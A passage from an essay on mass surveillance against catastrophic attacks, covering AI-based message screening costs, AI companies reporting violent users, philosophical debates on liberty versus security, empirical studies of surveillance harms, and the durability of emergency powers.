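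### Why ordinary terrorism is an imperfect guide

Some differences between past terrorism and a catastrophic attack strengthen the case for surveillance. A programme that finds one plot in a decade is well worth running if the plot involves a pathogen that would kill billions, even though it wouldn't be worth running to stop bombs that kill dozens. No democracy has tried anything like the High-tech Panopticon, whose cameras could show what people are making, so we can infer little about it from the failure of phone records. Nobody can count the attackers who gave up because they expected to be caught, either.

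Other differences point the opposite way. Ordinary terrorists often belong to groups, which informants can join and whose messages the NSA can read. The agency detected Zazi because he wrote to a courier it was already watching. A person working alone might never send such a message. Society can also survive if police miss some ordinary plots, whereas missing one plot with a pathogen that kills billions might devastate civilisation.

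### What AI changes

Today Zazi might ask an AI system instead of a courier about his ingredients. If he used a company's service, the company could see the question. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, nobody else could see it without a camera pointed at his screen.

AI also makes it much cheaper to read what people write and say. Suppose a person writes, speaks and hears 30,000 words a day. Someone reading at normal speed would need two hours to get through them. For a model, they would come to about 40,000 tokens, the units in which models process text. At 10 US cents per million tokens, a price that small commercial models had already reached in 2025, reading everything would cost about $1.50 a year per person, or roughly half a billion dollars a year for the whole American population.

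Video costs far more than text. A camera that sends one picture per second for 16 hours a day, at about 250 tokens per picture, produces 14.4 million tokens a day. At the same price per token, that would cost about $530 per person per year, nearly four times the $140 in Bostrom's example. One picture every four seconds would cost about $130, which leaves almost nothing of the $140 for the device, the data connection and the staff. Monitoring everyone by video is therefore still expensive, though most governments could easily afford to read everyone's messages.

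Modern models also weaken the objection that there are too few past attacks to learn from. Older software had to match a pattern, whereas a model can read a conversation and recognise that somebody is trying to make a weapon, even if the method is new. This should reduce both missed attackers and false alarms. A government could have a cheap model read everything and a better one recheck whatever it flagged, though models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

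False alarms would be much easier to measure than misses. If a system watched 100,000 ordinary people and flagged none of them, its developers could be about 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 3 in 100,000. To be equally confident that it caught at least 99 per cent of plotters, they would have to test it on about 300 real ones without a miss. No such group is available, and people pretending to plan an attack may not behave like real plotters. A government could therefore build a system and show that it rarely flags innocent people, but still not know how many plotters it would miss.

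### When an AI company notices a user

AI companies already run a limited version of this kind of search when they screen users' conversations for misuse. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account after conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and closed it. They did not tell the police because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from an OpenAI vice-president to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026).

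On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for spotting banned users had missed, and passed it to the police.

The detector raised its first alarm about eight months before the attack, so it was fast enough. The province has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Nobody can be sure what the police would have done with a warning.

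OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today. She also wrote that work on the criteria had begun several months before her letter of 26 February, but Global News could not get the company to say exactly when they had changed. If they changed before the shooting, rechecking closed accounts might have identified this one. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, reports that Altman offered such a review after the shooting.

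In a Florida case, by contrast, reviewers at Anthropic noticed a conversation in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun. The company reported her and deputies arrested her at home, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that she faces a second-degree felony charge. It was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (Slashdot, 2026). There was no attack, and nobody knows whether there would have been one.

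These cases show that a company can notice a potentially violent person early, but not how often it does. The public hears about flagged users who go on to kill, but rarely about those who never hurt anyone. Suppose a service has 500 million users and its new criteria lead it to report one harmless user in 100,000 each year. The police would receive 5,000 false reports a year, spread across many countries. That may be acceptable if the reporting prevents a few massacres, but no one could judge unless the companies published how many people they report and what happens afterwards.

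### Time, visibility and lawful activity

Bostrom's three conditions for intercepting an attack concern how long the preparations take, how visible they are and how closely they resemble lawful activity. A bomb, a pathogen and a software attack differ on all three.

| Attack | Time to prepare | What others might notice | Similar lawful activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb made from bought chemicals | days or weeks | purchases, smells, tests | some uses of each chemical, but few of the combination |
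| Pathogen | weeks or months | DNA orders, equipment, laboratory work | vaccine research and other biology |
| Software attack | hours or days | little, until it reaches the target | security testing |

A short calculation shows how time and visibility interact. If the authorities have a chance d of discovering a plotter on any given day, and preparation takes T days, then

chance of interception = 1 − (1 − d)^T

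If the authorities had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a plot each day, they would stop 77 per cent of bombers who need two weeks, but only 10 per cent of hackers who need one day. This calculation assumes that each day's chance is independent. The true figures for long plots are lower, because whatever hides a careful plotter one day will probably still work the next. The authorities also have to act before the attack. In the only case where bulk phone records arguably revealed a new suspect, New America found that the FBI waited two months before it began to investigate and tap his phone.

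Surveillance has the best chance of catching bombers, because their preparations are physical and few people have an innocent reason to combine the ingredients. Even so, the FBI had only days to stop Zazi's plot, and in the "easy nukes" scenario the authorities might have only minutes.

Software attacks are close to the worst case for surveillance. The same commands can be a crime or a security test, and a camera pointed at the attacker's screen would not show whether the network's owner had given permission. An AI agent may also carry out most of an attack while its user is asleep. The target's network administrators are more likely to notice, since they know whom they have given access, but they may have little time to react.

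Pathogens fall in between. Most of the novices in Hong's trial did not finish in eight weeks. Eight weeks is plenty of time for an investigation, but an officer watching through a camera would see somebody moving clear liquid between tubes, as thousands of biologists do every day. Suppose this resemblance cuts the daily chance of discovery to 2 per cent. Over 60 days, the authorities would still intercept about 70 per cent of attempts. If AI helped the attacker avoid mistakes and finish in 20 days, that share would fall to about 33 per cent.

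## What surveillance does to liberty, and whether security can be weighed against it

A system that intercepted 70 per cent of pathogen attacks might be well worth having if it did people little harm. But much of the harm would be lost liberty, and nearly everyone who lost it would be innocent. Politicians usually talk of balancing liberty and security. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this is possible, while other researchers have tried to measure what people lose under surveillance.

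### Trading liberty for security

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that a government may restrict liberty in an emergency whenever ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours it, and that judges should not second-guess the decision. As Christianity Today explains, they claim that governments weigh security against liberty better than courts do in emergencies. They do not defend any particular measure that followed the September 11 attacks.

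Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, describes the trade-off between the two as a frontier. If a policy is on the frontier, no change can increase security without reducing liberty, or increase liberty without reducing security. If it is below the frontier, a better policy could increase both. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records was probably below it, because it did almost nothing to stop attacks. Somebody who accepts the trade-off can therefore still reject much surveillance because it adds too little security to justify the loss of liberty.

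According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, Posner and Vermeule favour deference to the executive because it knows more about security and can act faster, and because judges and legislators who try to correct its mistakes are unlikely to improve matters. Critics answer that frightened officials exaggerate threats. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also make people attend to real dangers, and that judges can panic too.

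Huq (2007), in *Foolish Deference*, calls the book the best case yet for unilateral executive power but objects that the Bush administration's record showed negligence and malfeasance, not superior competence. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, adds that people can often judge the executive only after it has acted, when it may still be keeping the relevant facts secret and partisanship may distort their judgement.

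The need to act quickly is a weak argument for comprehensive surveillance. Police who learn that somebody is about to release a pathogen may have no time to consult a judge. But a government would need years to build something like the High-tech Panopticon, long enough for a legislature to debate it and courts to review it.

### Waldron's objections

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the metaphor of balancing liberty against security in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). He pointed out that when people say "we" should give up some liberty for more security, they often mean that a minority should give up liberty so that the majority can feel safer. After 2001, for example, the New York police sent plain-clothes officers into Muslim cafés and shops.

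The High-tech Panopticon would at least watch everyone, but its mistakes could still fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the population each year, and members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population are ten times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. If each year's errors are independent, about 31 per cent of that group would be wrongly flagged at least once in forty years, compared with less than 4 per cent of everyone else. The group might be biologists or believers in an unpopular religion. If the system did save millions of lives, this unfairness would be a reason to compensate those people and correct the software, but probably not to switch the system off.

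Waldron also asked whether the measures work. People may accept a loss of liberty because they want the government to do something, whether or not it helps. In 2012 a senior New York officer testified that the reports on Muslim neighbourhoods had produced no terrorism leads in his six years in charge. When millions are at risk, even a small chance of success is valuable, so this objection is weaker for measures against a catastrophe than for measures against ordinary terrorism. It still rules out measures with no effect, however large the threat.

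His worry about a stronger state does not shrink as the threat grows. The state gains whatever power citizens give up, and governments killed far more civilians in the twentieth century than terrorists did. Millions of lives may therefore be at stake on both sides of the balance.

Waldron's remaining objection is that rights may not be tradable. A right offers little protection if it gives way whenever the benefits to others are large enough. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers a possible reply, based on the philosopher Henry Shue's work, that nobody can enjoy any right without security. If so, surveillance would protect rights as well as restrict them. But people need security against the police as much as against murderers, so the reply does not settle how much power to give the state.

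### What an exception for catastrophe would allow

Many theories that forbid trading rights for ordinary benefits make an exception for disasters. Robert Nozick, one of the strictest defenders of individual rights, left open whether people may violate those rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Michael Walzer allowed a "supreme emergency" to override the normal rules of war, but only if the danger was both terrible and imminent.

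Human rights law does not treat privacy as an absolute right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend it in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires and without discriminating solely on grounds such as race or religion. Even in such an emergency, states may not suspend the ban on torture. The claim that privacy may never give way is therefore hard to defend when millions of people are under threat.

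How widely an exception to a right applies depends on how a theory treats probability. Suppose a theory permits violating a right to save a million lives. Tapping the phone of somebody who is growing a pathogen that would kill a million people clearly qualifies. Putting cameras on everyone to remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the same attack would save an average of a thousand lives a year, far below the threshold. If the pathogen could kill a billion people, the average would be a million a year. A theory that counts expected deaths would then allow the cameras, but Walzer's, which requires a known, imminent danger, would not.

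Even a theory that allowed the cameras would not allow a government to use them however it liked. Preventing a pandemic gives officials no reason to search the recordings for tax evasion or to find out who attended a protest. It also doesn't justify imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter if temporarily barring them from laboratories would work as well.

An exception for emergencies is an especially poor justification for Bostrom's proposal to build the surveillance system in advance, because nobody yet knows what the threat will be. If a weapon as easy to make as his "easy nukes" did appear, the emergency might never end. Supporters would then have to defend surveillance as a normal condition of life, which is much harder than defending it for a few months of crisis.

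### Living at somebody else's mercy

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that people under surveillance can lose liberty before anybody misuses it. He holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them, roughly meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still has to stay in his favour. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) starts with domination in particular choices and uses it to explain what it is for a person to be dominated.

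Horňanová (2024), in *How to Be Free When the State Is Watching*, applies this idea to mass surveillance and concludes that a state with the capacity for it can dominate citizens even if it never uses that capacity. On this view, a warrant requirement protects people only if officials cannot drop it whenever they like.

Taken literally, this applies too widely, since any rich state could buy cameras. How hard it would be for the government to start watching people seems to matter. A government that would have to pass a law, win a court case and spend years installing equipment has much less power over its citizens than one that only has to change a setting. A surveillance system would therefore take away some freedom as soon as it was built, even if it was left on standby.

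Pettit's theory also counts against doing nothing. If ten million people could each release a deadly pathogen, everyone would live at the mercy of ten million strangers, even in years when none of them acted. A state that could reliably stop them would end that domination but might replace it with its own. Pettit thinks a state can interfere without dominating anyone if its citizens share control of it on equal terms, so his verdict would depend on who controls the state doing the surveillance.

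Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, doubts that republican freedom is possible. To escape domination by the government, the people must have the power to resist it, but then they also have the power to dominate any individual. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* is more hopeful, though it argues that the traditional republican safeguards are no longer enough to control surveillance. It proposes stronger privacy protection and a new countervailing power dedicated to checking surveillance.

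### What people stopped reading after Snowden

Surveillance may have a "chilling effect", changing the behaviour even of people who never become suspects. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect by comparing visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA became public. He chose the articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, using a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data covered more than 81 million page views from January 2012 to August 2014.

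Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million, or 19 per cent. In a statistical model that allowed for existing trends, the immediate drop was almost 30 per cent. Much of that drop depended on the article about Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the drop was just under 20 per cent, and a rise of about 30,000 views a month became a fall of about 33,000.

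Penney also compared the 31 articles most likely to worry readers with 25 about security agencies and related subjects. Views of the worrying articles immediately fell by more than a quarter, while views of the others hardly changed. This makes it less likely that people had simply lost interest in Wikipedia or in national security.

The comparison was not a true experiment, because the news reached readers of both groups of articles. The Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months earlier and may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, which would make the later fall look larger. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint. Sören Preibusch used data on web searches and privacy software up to January 2014 and found that changes in behaviour faded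 quickly.

The study is reasonable evidence that some people avoided reading lawful material for a while, and weaker evidence that they kept avoiding it. The High-tech Panopticon might have a larger effect because nobody could forget about a camera they were wearing, though people might get used to it. We cannot tell from the page counts whether any of the people who stopped reading were would-be attackers.

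### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi had about 189,000 informers in 1989, roughly one for every 90 East Germans. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, examined whether places with more informers still fared worse after Germany reunified in 1990. The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that already had problems, so Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring areas on either side of administrative district borders, where informer density could differ although the people were otherwise similar. They also used features of the Stasi's administration to isolate differences in informer density that local conditions had not caused.

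More informers led to a lasting reduction in trust in other people and in institutions. The working paper, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), also reports lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. If surveillance reduced world output by even 1 per cent, the loss would be about $1.2 trillion a year, slightly more than the whole price of Bostrom's system.

That 1 per cent is only an illustration, and a camera network might damage trust less than informers did, since many East Germans learned that a colleague, friend or even husband had reported on them. The Stasi also ruined careers and imprisoned critics, so the study cannot separate the effects of being watched from those of living under a dictatorship that used what it learned. It does suggest that some of the harm can outlast the surveillance, which makes a temporary system more harmful than it looks.

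### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with public contracts for facial recognition. Local police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police cannot control and which makes protests more or less likely, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The effect of weather on protests was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, and half as large where they had similarly large stocks of both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such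 as hospitals and schools.

A year after buying AI, the police also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a modest real example of the state Amodei fears, one that needs fewer people to carry out its orders. Companies that won their first police contract after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years and were three times as likely to start exporting, so repression in one country may make surveillance tools available to other countries.

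The study has several weaknesses. Nobody controlled the weather, but officials chose how much police AI to buy, so places with more of it may have differed in other ways. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Censorship may have kept some protests out of the news, though the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

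Facial recognition can also identify protesters more easily than secret plotters, because protesters gather in public, whereas somebody growing a virus may stay at home. The evidence that AI helps a government suppress opposition is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would stop a catastrophic attack.

### What governments and AI companies allow in 2026

Democracies have begun to limit their own use of this technology. The European Union's AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions, such as preventing a terrorist attack. When an exception applies, the police must limit the search in time and place and, except in urgent cases, get approval beforehand from a court or an independent authority. But the act does not cover national security, which member states control themselves.

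In the United States the question has become a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. In early March he declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

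Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude but not to punish the company for refusing its terms.

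On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse still expected the full court to grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

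Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree over who sets the limit on mass surveillance. Neither court was deciding whether the government may conduct it, and the dispute does not show that the Pentagon planned to. "Any lawful use" leaves the limit to the law, and Amodei thinks American law would probably permit the government to record every conversation in public places. A company's refusal can prevent surveillance that the law permits, but only until the government finds another supplier. Anthropic's prohibition also protects only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people a worldwide system would watch.

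### Whether emergency powers end

People who accept emergency powers usually want conditions on them. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a president could declare an emergency alone, but that it would end after a week or two unless a majority in Congress extended it for two months. Each further extension would require a larger majority, rising from 60 per cent to 70 and then 80. Others emphasise independent courts, or a ban on using the information collected for anything except its original purpose.

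The record of whether such powers end is mixed:

| Power | Origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British identity cards | war, 1939 | the government abolished them in 1952, almost seven years after the war |
| American censorship of overseas mail | war, 1941 | the censors stopped in 1945 |
| American collection of private telegrams | wartime censorship | it continued in secret until 1975 |
| British "temporary" terrorism law | bombings, 1974 | Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law of 2000 replaced it |
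| American power to demand business records, Section 215 | attacks of 2001 | Congress renewed it several times, then let the expanded power lapse in 2020 |
| French state of emergency | attacks of 2015 | it ended in 2017, after six extensions, when parliament put several of its powers into ordinary law |
| Singapore's contact-tracing data | Covid-19, 2020 | the government closed the scheme down after the pandemic |

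Posner and Vermeule reject the "ratchet" theory, on which each emergency leaves people permanently less free. The table partly supports them, since several powers ended, but others lasted for decades or were made permanent by legislators. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample. Secrecy may affect how long a power lasts, because voters who resented showing an identity card could complain, whereas hardly anybody knew that the government was reading telegrams.

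An expiry date forces a debate, but legislators can renew the power each time. Repeated extensions kept Section 215 in force for more than eighteen years, and after it lapsed, investigators could still use it in cases they had already opened. Limits on use can fail sooner. Singapore's government had promised to use contact-tracing data only for that purpose, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police access to investigations of serious crimes.

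Ackerman's requirement that each extension of emergency powers win a larger majority would be a problem if the danger lasted. Once an extension needed 80 per cent, just over a fifth of legislators could end the only protection against a pathogen that kills billions. But without a rule like this, a government could renew its powers indefinitely by pointing to the same danger. The rule suits a system that people need only until they have built better defences.

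Surveillance equipment also stays in place after the legal power to use it ends. Designers could make cameras that stop working unless several independent bodies renew their approval, as Buterin suggests for AI chips. A determined government could replace such cameras, but that would take time, and people would notice.
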